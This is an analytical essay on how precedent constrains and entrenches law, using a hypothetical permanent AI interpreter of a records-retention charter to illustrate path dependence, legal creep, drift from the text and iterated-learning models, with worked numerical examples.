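When records differ only in how long somebody kept them, as in the original example, we can calculate how much freedom past rulings leave. Under the result model, if the interpreter has allowed somebody to keep a record for 40 days, it must also allow 39, and if it has forbidden 65, it must also forbid 70. It is free to decide only the cases between the longest period it has allowed and the shortest it has forbidden.

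van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint*, extend models of this kind to matters of degree and to incomplete information. They find that the models are monotonic, which means that new precedents never undo the constraints that old ones imposed. The open stretch can therefore shrink but never grow, as long as the interpreter doesn't overrule anything.

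Suppose that cases are spread evenly at random between 0 and 100 days, and that the interpreter decides them all correctly. To find the average length of the open stretch after n cases, imagine bending the 100-day line into a circle, so that day 100 meets day 0. Mark the 50-day limit on the circle, and then mark the n cases. These n + 1 marks divide the circle into n + 1 gaps. Since the cases can fall anywhere with equal probability, no gap is longer on average than any other, and each averages 100/(n + 1) days. The open stretch consists of the two gaps next to the limit, one on each side, so its average length is

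2 × 100/(n + 1) = 200/(n + 1) days.

That is 20 days after 9 cases and 2 days after 99. The circle introduces a small error because a gap can run across the join. The exact average is the formula's result multiplied by 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, a difference of about 0.02 days after 9 cases.

After nine cases, the interpreter is free to choose in about one new case in five. After 99, it is free in about one in fifty. If we add up these probabilities from the beginning, the interpreter has a real choice in about nine of its first hundred cases and in only about 27 of its first million, so it makes nearly all of this law very early.

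In practice the stretch would probably close even faster, because people seldom go to court over questions that past rulings have answered. If every new case falls at random within the open stretch, each correct ruling removes between a quarter and a half of it on average. After nine cases, less than 8 days would remain open on average. Under the rule model, a single ruling could close the whole stretch by announcing a limit, though that limit might be wrong.

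The interpreter has much more freedom when cases differ in many respects. Suppose the permitted time depends on how sensitive the record is, and sensitivity comes in degrees. If the interpreter has forbidden a hospital to keep a record for 65 days, it must forbid 70 days for a record that is equally or more sensitive. But it can rule either way on keeping a less sensitive record for 70 days, because the longer time strengthens the case for erasure while the lower sensitivity weakens it.

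On a chart with days along one side and sensitivity along the other, the correct limit is now a sloping line. Past rulings settle a case near this line only if one of them falls in the small corner between the case and the line. For a case ten times closer to the line, that corner is ten times narrower and shorter, so only a hundredth as many rulings fall in it. Making the unsettled band ten times thinner therefore takes about a hundred times as many cases, compared with about ten times when only the days vary and about a thousand times when cases differ in three respects.

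Cases on a real legal question can differ in far more than three ways. *Thinking and Open Ideas*, a set of unrefereed working notes for a model of precedent, gives the example of American equal protection law, where cases vary in dozens of ways and even hundreds of decisions cover the possibilities thinly.

The reason model closes questions faster, because facts that the court did not rely on do not count. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on using formally verified law to train legal AI, predicts that the range of open questions will narrow as courts rank more reasons. In its example, a court has already ranked danger and speed above recreation, which decides the case of a motorised scooter. An ambulance raises a reason that no court has weighed, so the court can decide that case either way. A permanent interpreter would keep meeting new reasons as long as people invented new uses for records.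 It might therefore have plenty of freedom on new questions even when it had almost none left on old ones.

### Why the order of cases matters

If the interpreter decides every case about days correctly, the order of the cases does not affect where the law ends up. Nine correct rulings leave the same range of days undecided, whatever their order. Order can matter when the interpreter's views conflict with one another, even if each view seems right when considered separately.

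*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, by the political philosopher Christian List (2004), describes a decision-maker that considers connected propositions one at a time. If its earlier decisions logically settle the next proposition, it accepts what they imply. Otherwise it follows its own leaning.

Suppose that somebody has drawn up a family tree that includes a living cousin, and that nobody needs it any more. The cousin wants it gone. The interpreter leans towards three views:

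- A family tree is a record about a person.
- Every record about a person must be erased once nobody needs it.
- This family tree need not be erased.

The interpreter cannot consistently hold that family trees are records, that all unneeded records must be erased, and that this unneeded family tree may stay. The order of the cases determines which view it gives up. If it first rules that family trees are records and that all unneeded records must be erased, it has to order the erasure of this one. If it first rules that family trees are records and that this one may stay, it has to give up the general duty to erase, so businesses no longer have that duty for old customer files. If it starts with the general duty and then lets this family tree stay, it has to hold that family trees are not records, which puts every other family tree outside the charter too. One interpreter with the same leanings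 can therefore produce three different bodies of law.

List proves that the outcome depends on the order in which questions are decided only when the decision-maker's leanings violate certain requirements of rationality. A bench can violate them even when every judge is consistent, because a different majority may support each of the conflicting views. A lone interpreter could do so only if it held the conflicting views itself.

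An interpreter can issue conflicting rulings without being careless. Suppose it considers three views that can't all be right, and gives each a two-thirds chance of being right. These estimates are consistent because any two of the views can be true together. But a court has to turn its estimates into definite rulings, and if it accepts each view that seems more likely right than wrong, it will accept all three.

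The founding text helps somewhat, because the duty to erase unneeded records is close to its wording, although one could argue that sealing a record also counts as no longer keeping it. An interpreter that treated this duty as fixed would never give it up for the sake of a family tree. But if it still leaned towards both of the other views, whichever it adopted first would rule out the other. It could avoid this by noticing the conflict and weighing the two views together before ruling on either, which means looking beyond the question the parties brought.

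List shows that path dependence lets people influence the outcome by controlling the order of decisions. A genealogy society could start with a case about the most sympathetic family tree it can find. Privacy campaigners would do better to seek a ruling on the definition of a record first, in a dispute over something unpopular, such as a debt collector's chart of a borrower's relatives.

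## Why do early mistakes stay in the law?

Suppose the founding text lets a clinic keep a record for at most 50 days, but in one of its first cases the interpreter wrongly rules for a clinic that has kept one for 70. If that ruling binds, the interpreter must also allow every shorter period, including those between 50 and 70 days. If cases are spread evenly between 0 and 100 days, a fifth of them fall in that range, so an interpreter that hears a million cases a year will decide 200,000 of them wrongly each year because of the early ruling.

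Following precedent leaves the expected number of errors unchanged, but it makes the actual number depend on the first reading. Suppose the interpreter's reading of the limit could fall anywhere between 30 and 70 days with equal probability. If it reads the text afresh each time, it misses by ten days on average and gets about 100,000 cases a year wrong. If it keeps to its first reading, the expected number of errors is also 100,000 a year. However, a first reading of 50 days would produce no errors, while a first reading of 70 would produce 200,000 a year, all in favour of the people who keep records.

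The harm would be greater than the interpreter's own files show. Once hospitals know that 70 days is safe, more of them will keep records that long, and patients will stop bringing cases they are sure to lose. The number of wrong rulings could fall almost to zero even as hospitals keep more records too long.

Strict stare decisis requires the 70-day ruling to stay. But mistakes also survive where people are free to correct them, and lawyers have borrowed an explanation from economics.

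### Railway gauges and the cost of switching

In law, path dependence means that the rules that develop depend on which cases came first and how the court decided them. Economists use the term more broadly. Douglas Puffert, in an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it when he built railways. Engineers have mostly favoured wider track, but over half of the world's routes still use Stephenson's gauge.

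The economist Paul David identified three conditions that can together keep such a choice in place. First, the parts have to fit one another, so a railway can't change its track without changing its wheels. Second, there are increasing returns, because a gauge is worth more to each railway when its neighbours also use it. Third, the investment is hard to reverse.

The 70-day ruling could meet all three conditions. A hospital's deletion software has to match its backups and its contracts with insurers. Hospitals that exchange records benefit from using the same limit, and they can't recover what they have spent on their systems. The ruling becomes entrenched because it is expensive to undo, whether or not it was right.

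Another economist, Brian Arthur, showed how the worse option can win even when everyone chooses sensibly. In one of his examples, technique A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Technique B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. The first user picks A. That makes A slightly more attractive and leaves B at 4, so everyone afterwards picks A too. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those ninety people had adopted it instead.

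Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people in a real market would not let this happen. An owner of B who could foresee its value could sell it below cost to the first users and make his money back later. If nobody finds it worthwhile to switch, switching presumably costs more than it gains, and the outcome is the best one available. Liebowitz and Margolis thought path dependence showed a market failure only if people could have foreseen the better outcome and reached it at a worthwhile cost, and they doubted that anyone had found a real example of this.

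Much of this argument was about the QWERTY keyboard. David thought QWERTY had won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first, and had later kept out the Dvorak keyboard, which he considered better. Liebowitz and Margolis found the experiments behind the Dvorak keyboard's reputation dubious. They cited studies that put its advantage at no more than 2 to 6 per cent, too little to pay for retraining typists.

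Puffert replies that people usually have to choose before they know how the alternatives will turn out. They may have no way to avoid the worse outcome, but history still determines which outcome they get.

The objection is weaker for a court than for a market. Nobody owns the 50-day limit, so nobody can profit by promoting it. Only the interpreter can correct its ruling, and strict stare decisis forbids this, even if the interpreter knows the right answer and the correction would cause very little disruption. The doctrine can therefore preserve the kind of remediable mistake that Liebowitz and Margolis expected markets to remove.

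Their test is more useful when a correction would be expensive. If hospitals have built their systems around 70 days, an economist might reasonably call the old limit efficient. A patient whose record should have gone on day 50 could reply that the founding text gave her a right, whether or not that right was efficient.

### How precedent makes law path-dependent

Oona Hathaway argues in *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001) that stare decisis makes the common law path-dependent in three ways, which she draws from economics, biology and rational choice theory.

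Increasing returns work through repetition, because each decision makes the next more likely to take a particular form. This can happen with a single judge. Under strict stare decisis, the first 70-day ruling already settles the question, so repeating it adds little. Repetition does more harm under *jurisprudence constante*, because an interpreter that leans towards 70 days will soon have a settled line of 70-day rulings, though together they are hardly better evidence than the first alone.

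Evolutionary path dependence means that law, like a species, goes through long stable periods broken by bursts of change, and each burst has to start from what already exists. *Evolution of Common Law Systems*, a study of citations among 760,000 US federal opinions, found a pattern that fits this fairly well. Hundreds of small clusters of cases formed in each decade, and more than 90% of them disappeared within twenty years, but every major field had a single line of citations that lasted at least a century. Clusters may have disappeared because judges stopped getting cases of that kind, not necessarily because they corrected a mistake.

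A permanent interpreter would have the long stable periods, but not the bursts of change that come when new judges join a court. New technology or evidence could still prompt the interpreter to reconsider. Otherwise, the 70-day ruling could go unquestioned for centuries.

Hathaway's remaining kind, sequencing, depends on the order in which a court considers competing alternatives. She associates it with a process that involves many actors. A lone interpreter has no fellow judges, but if its own leanings conflict, litigants could still exploit the order of cases, as in the family-tree example.

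A mistake becomes harder to remove as courts build other rules on it. In *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, John Bell (2013) calls a rule embedded to the extent that other parts of the law depend on it, especially when the organisation of the legal system supports it. Suppose the interpreter later rules that patients may inspect their records for 60 days and must make any complaint about them within 65. Both rulings assume that hospitals may keep records for at least that long, so to restore the 50-day limit, the interpreter would also have to change the rules on inspection and complaints. One interpreter deciding every kind of dispute could embed its mistakes very quickly, because it would have strong reasons to make its rulings fit together.

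Precedent can also hide the need for a change. Clayton Gillette (2000), in *The Path Dependence of the Law*, argues that following precedent limits a court's ability to adapt to new conditions and may make the court less likely to notice them. A judge who sees nothing new in a case can cite the old ruling without justifying the result again. Suppose the interpreter was right to allow 70 days at first, because clerks needed three weeks to copy paper files, but machines now copy them overnight. A new case about a 65-day record looks just like the old ones, since the parties aren't disputing how the files are copied. The interpreter would discover its mistake only if it asked again why 70 days had been necessary.

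Hathaway concludes that, other things being equal, courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where the disadvantages of path dependence are especially great. In *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, Frédéric Sourgens (2016) defends path dependence. He argues that slow development from precedent lets a society govern and improve itself, and over time brings in people whom the law used to exclude. He does not use the more common defence, that path dependence protects reliance, and points out that people may have come to rely on a deeply questionable practice. His argument has less force under a permanent interpreter, because people who want an improvement can neither amend the text nor choose another judge.

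### When every investigated case comes out right

A legal system can accumulate mistakes even if its highest court never decides a case wrongly. *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) shows this with a model in which the link between the facts of a case and its right outcome is complicated. Its example is the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. Judges can roughly rank searches by how intrusive they seem, but they can't be sure whether a particular search is reasonable until they examine it.

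The model represents the link between facts and outcomes as Brownian motion, a random path like that of a speck of dust in water. The path slopes one way overall, so judges have some idea what to expect, but it has unpredictable ups and downs. All the judges want the same results. A high court can hear one case at a time and see exactly where the path lies at that point, but each hearing takes resources. Lower courts decide everything else. For a case between two precedents, their best estimate lies on a straight line joining the nearest precedent on either side.

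A permanent interpreter would both investigate some cases fully and decide the others by analogy. Setting aside the 50-day limit, suppose that whether a hospital may keep a record depends on how much the record reveals about the patient, on a scale from 0 to 100. The more it reveals, the weaker the case for keeping it usually is. Each record also has a score, which is positive if the charter allows the hospital to keep it and negative if the hospital must erase it. The interpreter has investigated an appointment list at 20 on the scale, which scores 6, and a therapist's notes at 80, which score −3. A straight line between these points crosses zero at 60, so for now the interpreter lets hospitals keep anything below 60 and orders them to erase the rest.

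Two kinds of record don't fit this pattern. A credit report, at 50, scores −1 because the hospital has little use for it. An allergy list, at 70, scores 2 because doctors need it. If the interpreter investigates the credit report next, its cut-off drops to about 46, and it will order hospitals to erase allergy lists. If it investigates the allergy list instead, its cut-off rises to 74, and hospitals may keep credit reports. Each sequence leaves a different mistake in the law, even though the interpreter ruled correctly in every case it investigated.

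It could fix both mistakes by investigating both records, but it may never investigate the second. Callander and Clark prove that the high court in their model eventually stops hearing new cases, because hearing each one takes effort and the expected benefit shrinks. Once it has stopped, it learns nothing that would give it a reason to start again. In the example, an interpreter that has investigated the credit report has rulings for erasure on both sides of the allergy list, so it may well decide that another investigation isn't worth the effort.

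If it investigated both, its law would go from one cut-off to three, at about 46, 57 and 74. Callander and Clark find that in their model, doctrine can become more complicated in this way but never simpler.

Courts sometimes reopen questions that seemed closed. Based on the model, new kinds of facts may be the reason. A colonial ordinance of 1647 provided for private ownership of beaches in what is now Maine, and nineteenth-century courts had largely settled its meaning. Courts reconsidered the question in the 1980s, after ordinary people had begun to use beaches for leisure, but continued to uphold the owners' rights.

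An AI that could investigate with little effort would carry on for longer than the court in Callander and Clark's model. But much of the burden of an investigation falls on witnesses and on the parties, who have to find the evidence, and a faster judge doesn't remove that burden. The model also doesn't explain the 70-day mistake, because its high court sees the right answer in every case it hears and so never has a reason to reverse one of its own rulings.

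### A court that lives forever

Baker and Mezzetti's *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (2010) models something closer to the permanent interpreter, "a single court that lives forever", whose judges all have the same preferences. Activities lie along a line, and those below some threshold are lawful, but the court doesn't know where the threshold is. One random case arrives each period. The court can investigate it at a cost C and learn for certain which side of the threshold it is on. Or it can decide by analogy with earlier cases, which costs nothing but risks an error that costs society L.

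This court follows precedent by choice, to save effort. Suppose it knows that 40 days is lawful and allows 41 days without investigating. It errs only if the threshold lies between the two. If the court stops investigating cases within a small distance ε of one it has already investigated, the effort it saves is proportional to ε. Its expected loss from errors is proportional to ε², because an error requires both the case and the threshold to fall within the same narrow strip. When ε is small enough, the saving exceeds the loss, however serious errors are, so the court always relies on precedent to some extent.

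A court relies on precedent less when errors do more harm. Baker and Mezzetti use this to explain why the US Supreme Court avoids constitutional rulings where it can, since legislators can't simply pass a law to correct them. The mailbox rule in contract law, under which an acceptance takes effect when somebody posts it, is at the other extreme. Courts have made few exceptions to this rule, and it does little harm where it fits badly because the parties can write their own terms. By the same reasoning, an interpreter of a text that nobody can amend should investigate more cases than an ordinary court would.

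A rational court may also treat like cases differently. Suppose the interpreter knows that keeping a record for 20 days is lawful and keeping one for 80 days is not. To save effort, it allows anything up to 40 days, forbids anything from 60 days up and investigates the cases in between. A clinic that has kept a record for 60 days loses without an investigation. Then the interpreter investigates a 49-day case and finds it lawful. The threshold must now lie between 49 and 80 days, so the interpreter might reasonably start to allow anything up to 61 days, and the next clinic with a 60-day record would win.

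The interpreter has learned something true, yet gone from a right answer to a wrong one. Baker and Mezzetti still defend such inconsistency, because the court is making the best use of what it knows at each point. Sticking to the old cut-offs would produce more errors on average.

Whether the court ever finds the threshold depends on the costs. If an investigation costs no more than half as much as an error, the court keeps learning until it has the right answer. If an investigation costs more than that, the court stops once the undecided part of the line, as a share of the whole, is no larger than

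4(1 − δ)(2C − L) / (δL),

where δ is again the discount factor, the weight the court gives to the next case compared with this one. This formula assumes that the threshold and the cases are equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. When the court stops, it sets its limit in the middle of the undecided stretch and leaves it there, knowing that it is probably a little off.

If an error costs 10, an investigation costs 6 and δ is 0.9, the court stops investigating when about nine days remain undecided. Its limit could then be wrong by up to four and a half days and produce as many as 44,000 wrong rulings in a million. If δ is 0.99, the court continues until less than a day remains. Living forever is an advantage in this model, because an interpreter that expects to hear a million cases a year has reason to care about the next case almost as much as the present one. Its remaining error should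 therefore be tiny.

That result depends on investigations never giving a wrong answer. Baker and Mezzetti say in a footnote that mistakes wouldn't affect their main results over the long term, because earlier errors would cancel out. This is plausible if the errors are random, but not if they all lean the same way. If the interpreter always reads "necessary" twenty days too generously, each investigation will agree with the last, and the interpreter will settle on 70 days. Nothing in its record will look wrong, because its rulings are consistent and the undecided stretch has shrunk to almost nothing.

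How the interpreter reached the 70-day ruling also matters. If it ruled by analogy, a court like Baker and Mezzetti's would drop the ruling after fully investigating a 55-day case and finding it unlawful. If it ruled after a full investigation, the court would treat everything up to 70 days as settled and never investigate a 55-day case. Under strict stare decisis, the ruling would bind either way.

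### Would the law correct itself?

Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, thought the common law "works itself pure". Modern scholars have proposed several ways this could happen without any judge trying to fix the whole system.

One way the law can improve depends on judges who disagree. Baker and Mezzetti describe a 2007 model by Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, in which judges with different preferences can't overrule earlier cases but can distinguish them by bringing in a new kind of fact. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that this improves the law on average, despite the judges' biases. Suppose a judge who favours hospitals has allowed 70 days. A judge who favours patients can't overrule that, but she can hold that it doesn't apply to psychiatric records. Her exception limits the damage and makes the law account for how sensitive a record is, which the first judge had ignored.

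A lone interpreter would keep only part of this benefit. It could still distinguish its old rulings when new kinds of facts came up. But if it leans towards hospitals, no later judge with the opposite leaning will look for ways to narrow the 70-day ruling. The interpreter may also be quicker to see distinctions that help hospitals than those that help patients.

Litigants might correct the law's mistakes instead. In a model that Paul Rubin published in 1977, people go to court over inefficient rules and settle their disputes under efficient ones, because they gain more by overturning an inefficient rule. Inefficient rules therefore come before the courts more often, and efficient rules would be in force most of the time even if judges decided at random. George Priest proposed a related model in the same year.

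Suppose that whenever the 70-day limit is the law, somebody challenges it every year, but when the 50-day limit is the law, the chance of a challenge is only one in ten each year. At each challenge, the court tosses a coin to choose between the two limits. The 70-day limit, which is the bad rule, then has a 50% chance of ending in any year, while the 50-day limit, the good rule, has a 5% chance. Over the long run, the 50-day limit is the law about 91% of the time.

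Repeated litigation improves the law only if the judge sometimes gives a different answer. If the coin is replaced by an interpreter with a constant bias that chooses 70 days in 99 of 100 challenges, the bad 70-day rule has a 1% chance of ending in any year and the good 50-day rule has a 9.9% chance. The 50-day limit is then in force only about 9% of the time. If the interpreter is also bound by its first ruling, and that ruling was for 70 days, the 50-day limit is never in force.

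The model also assumes that people harmed by a bad rule will challenge it. A patient whose record stays on file for twenty extra days may not think it worth a lawsuit, while a hospital association has money and thousands of records at stake. Baker and Mezzetti suggest that a court might do well to rely less on precedents that favour the side that can bring cases more easily. A biased interpreter could adopt this policy, but it would still judge the reopened cases with the same bias.

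In *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, Todd Zywicki assumes for the sake of argument that the common law used to produce efficient rules and has become worse at it. He attributes the earlier success to weak precedent, competition among courts and a legal system that left people free to make their own arrangements.

Competition can't help a patient who has no other court to try, but the interpreter could choose to adopt weak precedent. This might matter because, in Zywicki's account of lobbying, interest groups will spend more to obtain a favourable rule if it is worth more each year or will last longer. A rule that earns hospitals $1 million a year is worth up to $20 million to them if it lasts twenty years, and far more if it lasts as long as the legal order does. Strict stare decisis under a permanent interpreter would give hospitals a strong reason to spend heavily on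 winning the first few cases, with the best lawyers and the most persuasive witnesses. Weak precedent would make those early victories less valuable. It would also let the interpreter correct a one-off mistake, but not one caused by a constant bias, which would lead it to 70 days again when it reread the text.

Private arrangements can sometimes work around a mistaken ruling, however many judges there are. The 70-day ruling allows hospitals to keep records for 70 days but doesn't require them to, so a hospital that wants to attract cautious patients can promise to erase everything on day 50. This works only because the ruling was too lenient. If the interpreter had wrongly set the limit at 30 days, a hospital and a patient who both wanted to keep her record for 45 could not agree to do so unless the interpreter also held that patients may waive the limit.

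## How can case law move away from the text it interprets?

A mistaken ruling such as the 70-day one does harm by remaining in force. Case law can also drift far from the founding text even when the first ruling was right. This drift can't begin while the interpreter applies a correct 50-day ruling only to claims at least as strong as the original one, because the ruling then never requires it to allow 51 days.

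The limit moves when the interpreter extends the ruling to a case that is merely similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes arguments from precedent, in which the old and new cases count as the same, from arguments from analogy, in which they are only alike. A clinic that has kept a record for 52 days can argue only from analogy with the 50-day case, but if it wins, its case becomes a self-precedent for the next clinic.

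Analogies can raise the limit, and precedent then keeps it from falling back. Without precedent, the 52-day ruling would be an isolated mistake. Precedent can also stop the rise. If the interpreter has already forbidden 55 days and stands by that ruling, no chain of analogies can take the limit that far. Case law is therefore most vulnerable to this drift where no record-keeper has yet lost a case. "Legal creep" is a good name for this sort of movement, taken from the title of Adam Rigoni's chapter *Precedent and Legal Creep*.

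### From poison to car wheels

Edward Levi, a law professor who later became US attorney general, gave a classic account of a legal category that widened in this way. His book *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) follows the cases that led to *MacPherson v. Buick*, the 1916 New York decision about the defective wheel. In the nineteenth century, a careless manufacturer was normally liable only to the person who bought the product from him. Courts made an exception for things dangerous in themselves.

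New York's highest court applied the exception in 1852 to a jar of poison that a dealer had labelled as dandelion extract. It refused to apply it to a flywheel in 1870 and to a steam boiler in 1873, but later accepted claims over a scaffold, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn. In 1916, Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the court that a thing counts as dangerous if it is reasonably certain to endanger people when made carelessly, a test that covers cars and many other products. He explained the boiler case by noting that the buyer had tested the boiler himself.

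Levi concluded that courts change a classification as they apply it. For example, poison is dangerous even when nothing is wrong with it, whereas a coffee urn is dangerous only when it is defective. Once courts classify both as dangerous, the category seems to cover anything that can hurt people if it is badly made, which easily includes a car wheel.

*One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) follows *MacPherson* through New York's mid-level appeal courts over the next thirty years and finds that its rule widened slowly, with many reversals. Courts in other American states and abroad accepted the decision's full implications more quickly. A permanent interpreter would have no lower courts to hold back an extension or give it time to see how the extension was working.

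The common law on this subject consisted only of earlier decisions, so *MacPherson* didn't depart from a founding text. The same kind of movement under the records charter would be drift, because the list of permitted periods would grow while the word "necessary" stayed in the text. Levi thought that a written constitution lets a court disregard its earlier cases and go back to the document, but this power can stop drift only if the court uses it.

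### Why small steps meet little resistance

Frederick Schauer's article *Slippery Slopes* (1985) describes a familiar argument in which someone concedes that today's decision is harmless but opposes it because a worse one may follow. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* describes how accepting a reasonable-looking argument today makes a person more willing to accept a bad one later. The clinic's argument that two more days make no difference works equally well at 50 days and at 98.

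Logic doesn't compel a court to keep accepting that argument, but the law professor Eugene Volokh tried to explain why courts might do so anyway in a 2003 article, *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, an extract on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, starts from the premise that legal rules are vague at their margins. Within a certain zone, most observers will accept whatever line the judge draws. Law can therefore move from A to B to C to D, although nobody would have agreed to go directly from A to D.

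Several of Volokh's reasons depend on having many judges. Members of a panel overlook small points in a colleague's draft because they have other cases to decide and must keep working with him. A judge who sees liability in four similar situations may accept the pattern without question and save her limited time for a precedent that looks out of place. An AI with no colleagues and plenty of time could avoid both habits. But Volokh also notes that academics and journalists rarely write about a small mistake, so the AI's outside critics would probably miss the same steps that a human court's critics miss.

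He adds that the law can drift without anyone campaigning for change. A judge faithfully applying a vague rule may stretch it slightly when one side in the typical case is sympathetic. She is used to defending her decisions as fully within the precedents, and may persuade herself that the rule was always this broad. An interpreter trained to write opinions like hers could pick up the same habit. Because each step would be small, detecting the drift would require comparing a ruling with the founding text, or at least with a much older ruling, rather than with the one before it.

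The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* suggests that judges are somewhat reluctant to rely on their own moral and practical judgement, so they may defer to the policy behind a past decision even when that decision doesn't bind them. An AI interpreter that defers to the policy behind its own earlier rulings is still relying on its own judgement, though it may not look that way.

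### Treating an uncertain ruling as true

A careful, impartial interpreter can still drift from the text. In *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, Capps (2026) asks why lawyers argue by analogy to precedents when, on the standard theories, a precedent has no legal effect outside its holding. He answers that to respect a precedent, a judge must assume its holding is true for the purpose of deciding the case and update her other beliefs in light of that assumption. He develops this with Bayesian epistemology, the study of how a rational person should revise probabilities given new information.

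This kind of updating can mislead the interpreter of the records charter. Suppose it thinks, from the text alone, that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70 days. In a 49-day case, the record-keeper has a 21 in 40 chance of being within the limit, slightly over half, so the interpreter correctly allows the 49 days.

If the interpreter then assumes that this ruling is true, the limit must lie between 49 and 70 days. The chance that a record-keeper at 55 days is within the limit rises from 38% to 71% (15 in 21), so the interpreter wrongly allows 55 days. Once it assumes that 55 is lawful too, it will allow 62, then 65, and so on towards 70. If the first case had been at 51 days, the interpreter would have narrowly and correctly forbidden it, then wrongly forbidden 45 days and drifted the other way. A two-day difference in the first case decides the direction of the drift,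 even though the first ruling is correct either way.

The problem is that the interpreter was only 52.5% confident in its first ruling but then treated it as certain. The same updating would be sound if a full investigation had established that 49 days was lawful. A ruling based only on the interpreter's own reading of the text gives it no new information about the text. The interpreter could record its confidence in each ruling and update only on what it had learned. But then it would no longer be treating the holding as true, which Capps says a judge who respects precedent must do.

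### How far small steps can take the law

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly the gap could grow. The figures here are illustrations, not estimates of how any court behaves.

If every ruling allows two days more than the last, the limit after n rulings is 50 + 2n days. After 25 rulings the limit is 100 days, and the interpreter allows every record in the example. None of those rulings raises the limit by more than 4%.

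The steps needn't all go one way, since patients can argue that 48 days is hardly different from 50. Suppose instead that each ruling copies the last limit with a random error, typically of half a day in either direction. Some of the errors cancel, so the typical gap grows with the square root of the number of rulings:

0.5 × √n days.

That is 5 days after 100 rulings and 50 days after 10,000, ignoring the ends of the scale. An interpreter that hears a million cases a year would make 10,000 rulings in less than four days.

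Going back to the text makes a great difference, even if the interpreter goes only part of the way. Suppose each ruling also moves the limit a tenth of the way back to what the text requires. If g is the present gap and e is the new random error, then

next gap = 0.9 × g + e.

Each old error now fades as new rulings arrive, and only about a third of it is left after ten of them. The typical gap stops growing when the fading balances the new errors, which happens at

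0.5 / √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.15 days.

It stays near that level however many rulings follow. Errors from a constant bias don't cancel, because they all lean one way. If each ruling adds 0.1 day in the record-keeper's favour but also closes a tenth of the existing gap, the gap grows until the two amounts are equal, at 1 day. Without any return to the text, the same bias would take the limit from 50 days to 100 in 500 rulings.

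| How far each ruling moves back to the text | Typical gap from random errors | Gap from a bias of 0.1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 days after 10,000 rulings, and growing | 50 days after 500 rulings, and growing |
| 1% of the way | 3.5 days | 10 days |
| 10% of the way | 1.15 days | 1 day |

All this assumes that the interpreter finds a limit of 50 days every time it reads the text. If it always finds 70, each ruling moves the law towards 70. If its readings are right on average but typically off by six days, and the errors are unrelated to one another, the typical gap rises from 1.15 to about 1.8 days. That is still much less than six days, because the case law averages many readings. But if the interpreter's way of reading changes gradually over the centuries, the case law will change with it.

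A court might have good reason to move only part of the way toward the rule it prefers. In *Stare Decisis* (Fernandez and Ponzetto, 2010), judges must argue that their decisions are consistent with precedent, which is harder the more they change the law. Each judge therefore makes only a small change. For example, if the harm is the square of the gap that remains between the law and the preferred rule, and the effort of justifying a change is nine times the square of the change, the best change is a tenth of the original gap. Fernandez and Ponzetto find that case law can evolve steadily in this way and tends to become more efficient, even when judges learn nothing new. In models where courts either obey precedents strictly or discard them completely, the law instead swings abruptly.

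So gradual change can improve the law. But cautious steps lead to whatever result the judges are aiming for, and an interpreter that wrongly took "necessary" to mean 70 days would move the law to that reading just as gradually.

The interpreter could also limit drift without rereading the text, by following the average of all its past rulings instead of the latest one. If it starts from a correct ruling and makes random errors of half a day, the average typically ends up 0.4 day from the text. With the constant bias, the average moves by about 0.9 day in 10,000 rulings and 1.3 days in a million. This method prevents most of the drift, but it entrenches a mistaken first ruling. If that ruling allows 60 days, the average stays near 60.

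### What a chain of learners remembers

Cognitive scientists have studied what happens when each learner in a chain learns from the one before. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) describes a model of such a chain. The first learner hears some utterances, works out which language probably produced them, and produces new utterances for the second learner. The second does the same for the third, and so on. All the learners have the same prior, a set of probabilities that represents how readily they would adopt each language before hearing any of it.

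The result depends on how learners choose a language. If they pick one at random according to the probabilities they have worked out, then in the long run the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals its prior probability, whatever language the first learner spoke. Griffiths and Kalish explain that this happens because the original utterances are a single piece of information, while the prior affects every step.

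The two-language example also applies to the charter. Suppose the interpreter keeps no text and decides each case after seeing only one earlier ruling. It gives the 70-day reading a prior probability of 60% and the 50-day reading 40%. The two readings disagree in half the cases, and 5% of the interpreter's rulings go against the reading it has adopted. If it starts with the correct 50-day reading, the chance that it holds the 70-day reading is 36% after one round, 50% after two and 59% after five. After that, the chance stays close to 60%.

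But a court usually adopts the reading it considers most likely to be right, rather than choosing one at random. Griffiths and Kalish show that learners who do this can exaggerate a weak preference. With the same numbers, the interpreter would hold the 70-day reading about 95% of the time, even if its prior favoured that reading by only 51% to 49%. Seeing more past rulings at each step would reduce this effect. In one of their simulations, the languages that learners disfavoured never appeared when each learner heard one utterance, but did when each heard ten.

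A charter with many unclear provisions would take longer to lose its original meaning than one with few, but not enormously longer. According to an abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, when languages differ in n yes-or-no features, the number of generations a chain of learners takes to lose the influence of its starting language grows in proportion to n log n. That is only slightly faster than the number of features grows.

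Some of this applies fairly well to a permanent interpreter. The proof assumes that every learner reasons the same way, which is doubtful for generations of people but plausible for one AI. The interpreter also resembles the chain to the extent that it decides new cases from recent ones, and the resemblance would be closer if its makers retrained it on its own rulings.

A real interpreter, however, could consult its whole case base. The result also requires some chance of moving from one language to another. If the languages never overlap and nobody makes mistakes, each becomes what Griffiths and Kalish call a "sink", and the first learner's language lasts forever. Under strict stare decisis, an interpreter that copies its 70-day ruling perfectly will likewise never drift back to its prior or to the text.

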